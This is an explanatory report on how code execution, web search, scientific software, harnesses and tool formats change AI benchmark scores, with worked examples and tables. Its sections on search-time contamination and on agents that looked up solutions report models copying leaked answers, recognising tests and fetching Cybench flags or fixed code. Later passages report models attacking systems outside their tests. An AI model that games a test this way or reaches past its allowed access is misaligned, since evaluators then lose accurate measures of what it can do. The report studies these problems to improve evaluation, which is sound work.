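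Four of GPT-5.6 Sol's six misses with code were server errors. The problems came from the same pool in both conditions, so the comparison is much better controlled than most of those in mathematics. Longer reasoning is also unlikely to explain the difference, at least for the small models. At depth 31, code raised their average token use by at most about 35%, and the 30-billion-parameter models often used fewer tokens with code.

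### Taking execution away again

Code might help because writing a program leads the model to a better method, or because the extra rounds give it a chance to notice mistakes. The researchers tested these explanations with an *ablation*, a comparison that removes one element and keeps the rest the same.

The Qwen3 reasoning models fell to the level of guessing once they could no longer run code, even though they could still see the history, including the working program and its output from a step at depth 31. Having up to three chances to revise their first prediction for the next step did not help. Over 500 trials, the smaller model went from 0.2% correct to 0%, and the larger one stayed at 0.4%.

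This experiment isolates the execution of the program. The models had a correct method, written as code that had just worked on an almost identical problem, and they had time to reconsider, but they could not run the code. Apple similarly found that pseudocode did not help with the Tower of Hanoi, but this experiment also showed that the same models could do the task when they could run code.

Running their programs also gave the models feedback. At depth 127, the larger model often needed only one run, while the smaller one needed several rounds of running and correcting its code. So part of a weak model's gain from running code comes from finding its own programming errors.

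A tool can also help without doing any calculation. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, another Apple study, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) trained small models with a fixed-size internal memory and gave them an external memory to read from and write to. One model trained on additions of up to five digits could then add 1,000-digit numbers. The gain on the Tower of Hanoi was smaller. But these models learned each task with the tool, so the study doesn't show that an existing model had a hidden ability to add.

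### The case for testing without tools

The Apple researchers give a reasonable explanation for not allowing tools. They wanted to know whether a model can understand a problem and carry out the steps, and they compare critics to a student who complains about integrating by hand because software can do it. They also note that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model may just recall one.

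That second point seriously weakens Lawsen's test. The program above works for any number of disks, so it is no harder to write for 15 than for 3. A correct answer shows that the model knows a standard programming exercise. It is very little evidence that the model could work out an unfamiliar procedure, and no evidence that it could follow one for 255 steps.

Following a long procedure without tools is an ability in its own right. *LEAD* (2026) studies it separately by giving models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping and asking for every move and the resulting position. This distinguishes badly chosen moves from mistakes in updating the board. The ability matters in work that a program can't do, such as applying a long set of written rules to a case where every step needs some judgement.

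The problem persists in newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine puzzles, includes models as recent as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and reports a sharp collapse in performance on the Tower of Hanoi.

But Shojaee and colleagues also question whether a model that can't reliably carry out steps in sequence could write complex code. The hidden-rule results give good reason to doubt this inference. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 almost always failed to carry out the procedure themselves at depth 127, but almost always wrote code that did it. This shows that failure at unaided execution is a poor predictor of failure at programming, although the programs were probably short, so the results don't settle what happens with complex software.

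### How to tell a missing tool from a missing ability

An evaluator can separate the two by running the same tasks under three conditions. The first is the original test without the tool. The second restores only the tool and keeps the same prompt, reasoning effort, token limit and number of attempts. The third removes the tool but puts its output in the prompt, so the model gets the result of the calculation without having to call the tool.

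| Tool restored | Output supplied | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score rises | Score rises | The model lacked only the tool |
| No change | Score rises | The model can't use the tool well enough, for example because it writes the wrong program |
| Score rises | No change | The tool does more of the task than the supplied output covers |
| No change | No change | The model lacks some other ability, or another limit holds the score down |

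In the hidden-rule task, the output to supply would be the answers with the effect of the known terms removed. Depth 0 is effectively this condition because it has no known terms. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the smallest model without long reasoning, did no better than guessing at depth 0, yet its results improved when it could run code. This case fits the third row of the table because the program also did the last step, which was finding the bits that the remaining data rows have in common.

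The third condition is useless if the tool's output is the whole answer, as in the Tower of Hanoi, because the model then only has to copy it. An evaluator can supply part of the output instead. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues came close to this when they gave Gemini the current position before each short block of moves. Gemini still failed at about eight disks, so it had some difficulty beyond keeping track of the position over a long answer.

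The marking rule also has to accept output that the model produces with the tool. When 0x4d44 gave Claude the 15-disk puzzle, Claude saved the moves to a file. A rule that counted only the reply would fail that attempt, and the score would stay at zero with or without the interpreter.

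## What does a score mean when the model can search the web?

When a model can search the web, its score reflects what it already knew, what it learned by searching and, sometimes, the test's own answers, if it found them online. Where researchers have measured the effect of finding those answers, overall scores changed by about five percentage points at most. Prior knowledge is often the bigger problem. On one well-known search test, a model answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts without searching.

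### Three ways in which search raises a score

Search can supply a fact that the model lacks. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark built on recent events, includes a question whose answer is WorkTime, a software product with a newly reported security flaw. One clue is that the product's name comes from a term related to labour, which was the subject of a World Health Organization report about three years before a total solar eclipse in North America. Another is that the product's Canadian developer has a name that includes a word for a nest-building bird. A model may know about the company and the report, but the flaw is too recent to be in its training data.

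A model can also use search to confirm an answer it already suspects. BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, has 1,266 questions meant to require persistent browsing. A typical one asks for the name of a place of learning that held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003, among other clues. These facts are old, so a model that remembers enough can guess the institution and then search to check it.

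Finally, the model can find the test's questions or answers on the web while taking the test, which is called *search-time contamination*. For example, an agent called Tongyi Deep Research was given a question from MedQA, which consists of questions from the US medical licensing exam. It found the marked answer on the homework site Chegg, dropped its own line of reasoning and gave that answer.

The score alone doesn't show which of these happened. o4-mini's gain from tools on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), for example, could include all three.

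### Are agents searching, or checking what they already know?

LiveBrowseComp gave models four attempts at each BrowseComp question without tools and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% this way and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 20.4%. With tools, their scores were close, at 73.0% and 69.8%, but search contributed far more to DeepSeek's.

Models score higher from memory with four attempts than with one, and smaller models remember much less. In *DeepStress* (2026), GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano scored at most 2% without search on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of web pages. But they answered 54% to 69% of the questions in HotpotQA, an older benchmark, without search, so a high HotpotQA score with search is weak evidence that a model can search.

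LiveBrowseComp then let six models search BrowseComp-Plus after removing every page that supported a correct answer. On average, the models solved 6.2% of the questions, compared with 26.1% without tools. The paper concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. I don't think this experiment shows that, because a model looking only for confirmation could have kept its correct guess. Many of the remaining pages were "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't support the answer, and they probably led models away from correct answers. A careful person who searched and found no support might also drop a correct guess.

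The search logs are better evidence. In more than half of the queries, the key information had first appeared in the models' own reasoning rather than in a page they had retrieved. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

The researchers built LiveBrowseComp to reduce the role of memory. Each of its 335 questions depends on a fact published in the 90 days before they built it, and they excluded widely reported events. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. (The paper's abstract puts the drop at 25 to 40 points, but its own results give 14 to 36.)

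The answers to the new questions are probably no harder to find by searching. People using only web search solved 30% of the questions they tried from BrowseComp and 31% of those from LiveBrowseComp. Most of the drop in the models' scores therefore seems to come from being less able to rely on memory. The ranking of models changed less than their scores. The four commercial models held four of the top five places on BrowseComp and the top four on LiveBrowseComp, though DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last to sixth.

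The agents knew almost none of the LiveBrowseComp answers beforehand, so nearly all of their score came from what they found by searching. Eight of the eleven agents scored higher than people, who scored 31% and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

### How often do agents find the test itself?

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the company Scale AI ran three of Perplexity's search agents on HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions). They then looked for retrieved web addresses that contained both "huggingface" and the name of the test. Hugging Face is a site where researchers share datasets. The agents retrieved such pages for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of GPQA questions.

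The agents did better on these HLE questions than on the rest, but the questions might have been easier. To check, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole HLE score is only about half a point, though small differences can change the order of leading models.

Search roughly tripled the HLE score of Sonar Deep Research, one of the Perplexity agents. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, the company had already removed questions that a web search made easy. Copies of the test on Hugging Face explain little of the gain, since blocking the site took away only a modest part of it. Restricting the agents to pages from before the benchmark's release also lowered their scores, but they stayed well above the scores without search. Later pages may contain copies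 of the test or just better explanations of the subject, so the date restriction doesn't isolate the effect of contamination.

The address check missed copies on other sites. The 3% figure also doesn't apply to other companies' agents. Han and colleagues found that agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved Hugging Face links.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked at many more sites and distinguished three levels of contamination:

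- **Benchmark metadata:** a search returns an address that points to a benchmark or a site with exam questions. The researchers detected this by comparing addresses with a list of site names and keywords.
- **Question context:** a page contains the wording of the question, or the passage it came from, without the answer. They measured the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, as a fraction of the question's length, and excluded pages that also gave the answer.
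- **Explicit answer:** a page contains both the question and its answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro read the retrieved text and judged whether it did. In a check against human labels on 160 questions, it found 83% of the real cases and raised no false alarms.

The researchers ran Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical and scientific questions. The percentages in the three middle columns are calculated from the paper's counts. A question can count at more than one level.

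| Test | Benchmark metadata | Question context | Explicit answer | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 31.5% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 29.8% | 2.9% | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA | 74.5% | 14.3% | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 40.6% | under 0.1% | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| HLE, 149 biology and chemistry questions | 48.3% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
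| Medbullets | 31.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |

The metadata figures probably overstate the problem. The keyword list includes common words such as "question", "quiz" and "test", so a search engine can return a matching page to an agent that was only looking for medical information. The agent did better on the flagged questions in four of the six tests and worse in the other two.

Explicit answers had a much clearer effect. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, 19% of the agent's tentative answers were right when it found a page with the answer, and 79% were right one turn later. (The first figure is low partly because the researchers counted turns with no answer yet as wrong.)

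Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated performance by up to 4% on the HLE questions. This seems to be the gap between the overall score of 24.8% and the 20.8% on questions with no flagged address, but the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which added at most two points, even if it would otherwise have got all three wrong. The effect may be slightly larger on MedMCQA, where leaving out the questions with leaked answers lowers the score from 87.3% to about 85%.

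A high leak rate doesn't always have a large effect on the score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but its score rose only from 97% without search to 99% with it. Valyu Deep Research, which searches more selected sources, visited no such pages for MedQA. It had many more leaks on PubMedQA, whose questions come from article abstracts in the medical database PubMed. The paper's main text gives a leak rate of 78% there, while the appendix gives 65 out of 100. Whether these leaks should count as contamination depends on what the score is used to claim, since a doctor with the same question would also want to find the abstract that answers it.

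*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest overall drop in accuracy. An open agent called Agents-A1 sought test material in 11.2% of its runs, and its accuracy fell from 63.4% to 58.3% when the researchers blocked access to such material. Their safeguards also block GitHub, a site for sharing code, so some of the drop may come from losing useful pages.

### Agents that looked up solutions

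In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised BrowseComp and found some of its answers. It also corrected the scores in the model's system card, the document that describes its tests. An improved check of the logs flagged 11 "unintended solutions" in the runs that used several agents at once. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran the 11 problems, and the model still solved eight. The overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic made the same correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved five of its 11 flagged problems on the second run, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

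These second runs show that a model that found a shortcut could often have solved the problem without it. For the single-agent runs, Anthropic simply marked the newly flagged answers wrong, which probably lowered the scores a little too much.

In 2025, CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its own agent tests for similar cases. One test, Cybench, has 40 hacking challenges from past competitions. In each challenge, the agent has to find a secret string called a flag. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by looking up a flag or a walkthrough online, and one in which o3 did. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough from the command line and searched it for the flag's usual opening letters.

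CAISI also checked 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix old bugs in public software. In two of them, o3 read a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. CAISI found no such case for the other four models. People confirmed each reported case, but CAISI warns that its review may have missed others. CAISI's instructions for Cybench didn't tell the models not to look up solutions, so the numbers don't show that the models would break an explicit rule.

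The risk may be growing as models get better at recognising tests. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports on a coding benchmark that originally allowed internet access because setting up the software is part of the task. In the benchmark's first results, fewer than 1% of runs showed signs of cheating. Claude Fable 5 then showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in 49.0% of runs on 50 tasks, compared with 16.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for GPT-5.5. Ehrenberg found that recognising a test and looking up its solution tended to go together. In one run, Fable 5 noticed that its task matched a change in a public project and checked whether it had network access to read the original code.

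### What do the remedies cost?

Testers can use a blocklist to stop agents from opening certain sites. Pang and colleagues block Hugging Face dataset pages, GitHub repositories and any address that contains a benchmark's name, and they also filter search queries and results. Real users can open all of these pages, and GitHub is often the best place to find the answer to a question about software. A blocklist also works only for copies of a test that someone has already found. Han and colleagues saw people upload open copies of restricted datasets, sometimes after removing the "canary string", a marker that helps developers keep a test out of training data. Research papers can leak questions too, and the LiveBrowseComp paper prints two of the benchmark's questions with their answers.

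Replacing the live web with a frozen collection of pages avoids most of this. *CAFE* (2026) describes one example, BrowseComp-Plus, which has supporting pages that people have verified, as well as misleading pages, and gives all agents the same local search tool. Other researchers can repeat the test under the same conditions, which is very hard to do on the live web. But real users search a much larger web that changes every day, so a good score on the collection may not carry over. Freezing the pages also doesn't stop models from answering from memory, as MiniMax M2.5's 44.5% shows.

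Fresh questions let the agent keep the same web access as a real user. But real users often ask about older or well-known things, where a model's memory helps. LiveBrowseComp leaves out most of these questions, so it measures search better than it measures overall usefulness. Fresh questions also take a lot of work to write and check. Three people tried to solve each LiveBrowseComp question, and the researchers rejected it if anyone succeeded within 30 minutes. Other reviewers checked the evidence. The questions then go out of date as new models learn the facts and copies spread online.

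Transcript review also leaves the agent's access unchanged, because testers look for leaks after the run. CAISI had too many logs to read by hand, so it used language models and found them more reliable when given the intended solution and examples of what to look for. Review can be expensive. Wang and colleagues spent $221 on the model that judged leaks, compared with $384 on running their main agent. Reviewers also need full logs, but Gemini Deep Research shows only the addresses it visited and a summary of what it found.

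A log can show that an agent saw an answer, but not whether the agent needed it. Anthropic reran the problems to address this. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) instead proposes comparing two matched runs, one given the correct answer and the other a wrong answer. If only the correct answer raises the score, the gain came from that answer and not from having more text to read.

The strictest remedy is to cut off internet access. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In its hacking tests, it allows agents to install software packages and visit a short list of approved sites. CAISI had seen agents use the internet mostly to install packages, but also to read documentation and to look up the factors of large numbers for cryptography challenges. Real programmers can do all of this, so an offline test can understate what a model would achieve for them. In a test of web research, cutting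 off access removes the ability the test is meant to measure.

Agents can find leaked answers even in an offline test. CAISI found that agents had taken a Cybench flag from a configuration file accidentally left in the environment. Cutting the connection does limit what an agent can do outside the test. Some 2026 tests with network access led to unauthorised access to outside systems, and CyberScoop reports that models in UK government hacking tests attacked systems unrelated to their task. Allowing a connection is therefore also a safety decision.

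## How does scientific software change the measured research ability of AI?

Scientific software can considerably raise a model's score on research tasks, but the harness the model runs in can matter just as much. On a physics benchmark, a code interpreter nearly doubled GPT-5's score, though only from 5.7% to 10.6%. On a biology benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored from 38.4% to 61.7% depending on the harness, even though every harness included the common scientific Python packages.

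Research tests are especially sensitive to tools because scientists do so much of their work through software. A biologist looks up genes in a database and runs an analysis package on the measurements. A physicist simulates a system that has no exact solution, and a mathematician may run a proof through a program that checks it. A test without any of these programs can still measure what a model knows or how well it reasons, but it doesn't resemble a real research job. Some tasks can't be done without tools. A file with the activity of thousands of genes in tens of thousands of cells doesn't fit in a prompt, so a model that can't run code can't examine the data.

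### The chemistry tools added to GPT-4

*ChemCrow* (2023), an early attempt to give a language model scientific software, added 18 tools to GPT-4. Some searched the web and the literature, and others handled questions about particular molecules and reactions. The system could also connect to a robotic laboratory. The researchers tried it on 14 tasks, such as finding molecules that act similarly to a known one.

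Experts rated ChemCrow 4.4 points higher than GPT-4 on a ten-point scale, according to *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025). ChemCrow's developers also used GPT-4 as an automated grader, but it could not distinguish ChemCrow's answers from clearly wrong ones that GPT-4 had given without tools. The grader probably failed because it had no chemistry tools of its own and could judge little except how convincing an answer sounded. An evaluator who relied on it would have concluded that the tools made no difference.

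When a system scores well with specialised tools, it is also unclear from the score which part of the system was responsible. In *LabFactory* (2026), AI agents built small research systems for particular problems. Some of these systems relied mainly on a predictor fitted to data, while in others a language model operated the tools. If a reaction predictor identifies the right product, the score mostly reflects the language model's ability to choose when to call the predictor.

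### One model in three harnesses

Later benchmarks avoid the grading problem by using problems whose answers a short program can check. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 146 problems from real work in spatial transcriptomics, techniques that measure which genes are active at each position in a slice of tissue. Each problem is a single step of an analysis. The model gets the data as they stood just before that step and a question in scientific terms, such as which of two cell populations separates more strongly along the main axis of variation. A program checks the answer, for example by comparing a list of genes with the expected one. The researchers also told some agents to guess from prior knowledge, and removed problems that the agents could solve without analysing the data.

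Claude Opus 4.5 attempted each problem three times in each of three harnesses. These were a basic harness adapted from coding tests, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and an agent built by LatchBio, which makes software for biologists.

| Claude Opus 4.5, by type of task | Basic harness | Claude Code | Latch harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality control (removing bad measurements) | 21.7% | 30.0% | 55.8% |
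| Normalisation (making measurements comparable) | 61.9% | 52.4% | 73.8% |
| Dimensionality reduction (summarising many genes in a few numbers) | 51.1% | 62.2% | 75.6% |
| Clustering (grouping similar cells) | 33.3% | 60.3% | 65.9% |
| Cell typing (identifying the kind of cell) | 35.9% | 38.9% | 57.7% |
| Differential expression (finding genes that differ between groups) | 37.2% | 46.2% | 64.1% |
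| Spatial analysis (relating cells to their positions) | 52.9% | 66.7% | 57.4% |
| **All problems** | **38.4%** | **48.1%** | **61.7%** |

The model could run common scientific Python packages in all three harnesses, so the 23.3-point difference between the first and last columns doesn't measure the effect of adding scientific software. The harnesses differed mainly in their prompts and in how they directed tool calls and organised longer work. For example, some might require intermediate checks or handle errors differently. Workman and colleagues kept the limits on steps and time constant within each harness, but the limits may have differed between harnesses.

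The model probably scored low in the basic harness partly because it stopped too early. It answered after a single step in more than a third of its runs, and only 26% of those runs passed, compared with 50% of runs with six or more steps. The longer runs may have been on easier problems, but a harness could quite plausibly raise the score a lot just by making the model check its result before answering.

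Workman and colleagues conclude that the better harnesses mainly helped with tasks that need many steps and intermediate programming. Claude Code's results fit this, since its largest gain was 27 points on clustering. But the Latch harness gained most on quality control, which depends heavily on judgement about the data. Claude Code added 8 points there and the Latch harness another 26. If Latch's prompt told the model how biologists usually treat such data, some of that gain came from the advice. The differences between task types are also uncertain, since normalisation, for example, has only seven problems.

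LatchBio built both the benchmark and the winning harness, and it employs all four of the paper's authors. They recommend using SpatialBench for "test-driven development", or improving an agent by repeatedly running it on the tests. If they developed their own agent this way, its 61.7% score probably overstates how well it would do on new data. The paper lists only 10 example problems in its public repository, which is too few for outsiders to repeat the comparison.

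This doubt applies less to the Claude Code result, which still shows a harness effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.3% in the basic harness and 45.1% in Claude Code. Its Claude Code score was higher than the score of the larger Opus 4.5 in the basic harness.

### Physics problems with and without code

The CritPt benchmark comes closer to isolating the effect of a tool. For *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 physicists write 71 unpublished problems based on their own research. Each problem is at about the level of a first project for a junior graduate student, and a typical one took over 40 hours to create. The answers are long numbers, complicated formulas or short programs, so a model is very unlikely to guess them. The researchers published one problem as an example and kept the solutions to the other 70 private for testing.

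The published example, about errors in a quantum computer, shows why code can help. Its second part is short enough to solve by hand. A circuit prepares two pairs of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), using one gate for each pair. After each gate, an error occurs with probability *p* and is equally likely to be any of 15 kinds. Three kinds leave the pair in the correct state, and of the other 12, four produce each of three wrong states. Each pair is therefore correct with probability 1 − 4*p*/5, and in any particular wrong state with probability 4*p*/15.

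A built-in check passes only if both pairs are in the same state, whether right or wrong. The probability of passing is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{4}{5}p\right)^2 + 3\left(\tfrac{4}{15}p\right)^2 = 1-\tfrac{8}{5}p+\tfrac{64}{75}p^2,$$

and the second term on the left is the probability of passing with the wrong state. The chance that the state is correct, given that the check passed, is then

$$F = 1-\frac{\tfrac{16}{75}p^2}{1-\tfrac{8}{5}p+\tfrac{64}{75}p^2}.$$

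The full problem has five gates, and errors from one can spread through the next. Each gate has 16 possible outcomes, counting "no error", which makes 16⁵ = 1,048,576 combinations. A program can go through all of them, while a person or a model without code has to find a way to group them.

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, five times on each problem. The table also includes its results on "checkpoints", the smaller steps that the physicists divided each problem into. In one version of the checkpoint test, the model had to build on its own earlier answers, and in the other it received the correct answer to each step before starting the next.

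| GPT-5, average accuracy | Full problems | Checkpoints, own earlier answers | Checkpoints, correct earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 5.7% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Code interpreter | 10.6% | 20.0% | 23.9% |
| Code interpreter and web search | 12.6% | 21.4% | 24.5% |

Code raised the average number of full problems solved from four to about seven and a half, out of 70. It also helped when the model already had the correct earlier answers, so it did more than keep earlier mistakes from carrying over. Web search added between one and two full problems, which could easily be chance. Zhu and colleagues take the small gain as a sign that the answers can't be found online. They gave tools only to GPT-5, so the results don't show how code would have affected the other models, none of which scored above 2%.

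Newer models have since improved on GPT-5's score by far more than tools did. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on the same 70 problems, with 35.7% without an agent harness. A good harness can still help a weaker model. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026) divides each problem among nine agent roles, one of which writes and runs Python while others plan the work or criticise the results. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 17.7% to 31.4% and Kimi K2.6's from 8.0% to 21.4%.

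The effect was even larger on the quantum-error problem. Gemini 3 Flash got it right in 2 of 40 single attempts, and it usually answered that no error ever goes undetected. With physics-intern it succeeded in all 20 runs. In one of them, the system had its Python agent count every combination. But physics-intern adds code, extra reviewing and many more model calls together, so we can't tell from this comparison how much Python contributed. The smaller gain that Zhu and colleagues measured for GPT-5 is better evidence of the tool's effect.

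The benchmark's creators have since released a revised version, CritPt v2, which Artificial Analysis runs offline with code execution. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* reports that seven frontier models solved 30 of the 70 problems in all five attempts. If each model solved all 30, they all scored at least 43%, higher than the best result on the original. Both the problems and the tools changed, so the higher scores can't be credited to code execution. Artificial Analysis now leaves those 30 problems out of the score it uses for its overall index.

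### What a proof checker adds

CritPt and FrontierMath grade only the final answer, whereas a proof assistant such as Lean checks the argument. A person or model writes the definitions, theorem and proof in Lean's language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules.

The formula for the minimum number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi, M(*N*) = 2^*N* − 1, shows how Lean differs from ordinary code. A Python program can confirm the formula only for particular numbers of disks. In Lean, a model would define M by the rule that each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. It would then prove that the formula holds for one disk, and that if it holds for a given number of disks, it also holds for one more. Once Lean accepts both parts, the formula is proved for every *N*.

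An expert normally has to read a model's mathematical proof closely, because a fluent argument can hide a small mistake. If the proof checker Lean has accepted the proof, the expert can concentrate on the definitions and the statement of the theorem. A human still needs to read these, since a model could define a quantity wrongly and then give a valid proof about the wrong quantity. Whether the model had web search or a hundred attempts doesn't affect the truth of a theorem that Lean has checked, but it does matter for a claim about the model's ability. A model that can run Lean while it works can find which steps fail and repair them, so its score partly reflects how many repairs the test allowed.

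In a 2026 example from physics, Joseph Tooby-Smith translated into Lean a published result on when a certain extension of the standard theory of the Higgs particle is stable. The translation exposed an error in the original literature, according to Hugging Face. Lean can't yet check most of theoretical physics, because physicists haven't written it down formally enough. Hugging Face considers this one reason why the subject is so hard for models, since no compiler or test suite can catch a wrong sign.

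### Giving every agent the same research tools

Latch and Hugging Face each compared its own harness with simpler ones. A buyer comparing two research agents may also be comparing different test setups, because each developer may have tested its product with a different search engine and collection of papers.

*AstaBench* (2025), from the research institute Ai2, provides a standard environment for testing AI agents on scientific work. Its search tools are realistic but controlled, so agents can look for papers under the same conditions. It also includes a large set of ready-made agents for comparison. The researchers tested 57 agents of 22 designs and concluded in October 2025 that AI had made progress on some parts of research assistance but was still far from solving the whole problem. Newer models may do considerably better.

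When two agents use the same standard tools, a difference in their scores must come from the models or the way their harnesses use the tools. But if an agent's main advantage is a better search engine, the scores won't reflect it. A laboratory deciding what to buy would want to know about that advantage, so it also needs results with each agent's own tools.

### Biology benchmarks and safety assessments

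LAB-Bench, released in 2024, tests practical biology skills such as understanding the literature, following laboratory protocols and interpreting figures. BixBench, released in 2025, tests longer analyses. According to the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), BixBench's basic unit is a "capsule", which combines a biological hypothesis or finding with the data, the analysis code, the conclusions and questions that a grader can mark.

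The newer benchmarks are closer to daily laboratory work. *LABBench2* (2026) replaces multiple choice with free answers and often requires the model to find a source or work with a file. It reports results without tools and with each model's available tools, mainly web search and code execution. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original LAB-Bench, depending on the model. *K-Bench* (2026) describes two other successors. LifeSciBench uses detailed criteria to mark free answers to expert-level questions, and BenchBench-Protocol builds its questions from changes scientists made to published protocols. A related benchmark, *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), covers the design of molecular cloning experiments.

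Safety assessments use some of the same tests to judge whether a model could help someone misuse biology. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) ran several models on LitQA2, the part of LAB-Bench whose questions usually depend on one particular paper. The models answered the questions both without search and with access to a searchable collection containing all the papers the questions came from. Search raised the scores greatly, and LitQA2 was the only test in the comparison on which any model reached human expert level.

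The low scores without search were therefore weak evidence of whether the models could understand a paper. But the scores with search may be a little too high, because the search collection consisted of the test's own sources.

The same reasoning applies to biological design software, which predicts or proposes the structure of molecules such as proteins. Much of it is freely available. A model's low score without this software is weak reassurance if a malicious user could install it, so a risk assessment should include the software that such a user could realistically obtain and operate. It should also compare the result with what the same person could do with the software alone. If the software accounts for nearly all of the result, the language model adds risk mainly by making the software easier to use.

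### Three failures that look alike

A model gets the same score of zero on a research task whether it can't do the science, it can't operate the software, or the testers never gave it the software.

Quality control on SpatialBench is an example of the first. A common step is to decide how many genes the instrument must detect in a cell for the cell to count as usable. Some spatial techniques detect few genes per cell, so a sensible minimum for them is between 5 and 20. Claude Opus 4.5's median choice was 10. Most of the other models had a median of 200, which suits a different technique and would discard many good cells. These models had the right software and could run it, but they made a poor scientific choice.

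Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 had trouble using the harness. They made about seven formatting errors per run, and 119 of their runs, about one in seven, failed after reaching the limit of 100 steps. Workman and colleagues count the formatting errors as genuine reasoning failures because a manual check found nothing ambiguous in the instructions. The errors are failures of the system as tested, but poor evidence of how much biology the models know.

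The LitQA2 test without search is an example of missing software, because the models couldn't open the papers that held the answers.

An evaluator can usually separate these cases by splitting the task. For quality control, the evaluator could first show the model a chart of how many genes the instrument detected in each cell and ask only for the minimum a cell needs to be kept. A wrong answer suggests that the model lacks the scientific judgment. Next, the evaluator could give the model the minimum and ask it to filter the data file and report how many cells remain. A model that chooses a good minimum but fails this part can't operate the software. If the model passes both parts but fails the original task, the evaluator should check whether the original environment had the necessary package and whether the model had enough steps to combine the two parts.

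Limits in the test environment can make a software problem look like a scientific one. Terminal-Bench-Science, a 2026 benchmark of 70 research tasks from several sciences, lets an agent work in a terminal and passes it only if every check on its result succeeds. In Artificial Analysis' runs, each command stops after 30 seconds, so the agent has to run any longer computation in the background. An agent that doesn't know this could choose the right simulation and still score zero on the task because the command stopped before the simulation finished.

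Some failures involve both science and software. SpatialBench's data files often contain results from earlier steps of the analysis. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 56.6% of the problems on which it looked at these results and 30.7% of the others. The Grok models looked nearly as often, but their pass rates were only 4 to 6 points higher when they did. Some of the difference may come from which problems had useful results to find, but opening the file was clearly not enough, because the model also had to recognise which results answered the question.

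## How do tool definitions and call formats affect a score?

A model can produce a correct fix for a program and still fail a coding test because the fix is in a format the harness can't apply. In one experiment on small bugs, changing only the file-editing tool raised a model's score from 6.7% to 68.3%. Effects that large are unusual. The scores of strong recent models typically change by about five points or less, but smaller models and models trained on a different format can lose much more.

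### One edit in three forms

Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Text editor tool*, gives an example of a program that won't run because a `for` line lacks its final colon. If a file named `primes.py` had the same fault, a harness could let the model add the colon in at least three ways.

With a typed function, the model fills in named arguments. The harness then finds the old text in the file and puts the new text in its place:

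```json
{"command": "str_replace",
 "path": "primes.py",
 "old_str": "    for n in range(2, limit + 1)",
 "new_str": "    for n in range(2, limit + 1):"}
```

With a patch, the model writes a block of text that marks the old line with a minus sign and the new one with a plus sign. OpenAI's models use a format whose rules appear in *Responses API Patches function*, a post on the company's developer forum:

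```text
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: primes.py
@@ def get_primes(limit):
-    for n in range(2, limit + 1)
+    for n in range(2, limit + 1):
*** End Patch
```

With a plain shell, the model has no editing tool and types a command into a terminal. Here it uses `sed`, a standard program for replacing text:

```bash
sed -i 's/range(2, limit + 1)$/range(2, limit + 1):/' primes.py
```

All three calls leave the same file behind, but they can fail at different points.

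| Where it can fail | Typed function | Patch | Shell command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tool | The model edits through the shell instead | The model wraps the patch in a shell command | The model picks an unsuitable program |
| Filling in the arguments | The old text is off by one space, or occurs twice in the file | A line lacks its plus or minus sign, or the surrounding lines don't match the file | The pattern matches the wrong line, or none |
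| Escaping text | Quotation marks and line breaks need special codes | Little to escape if the harness accepts plain text | Some characters have special meanings for the shell or for `sed` |
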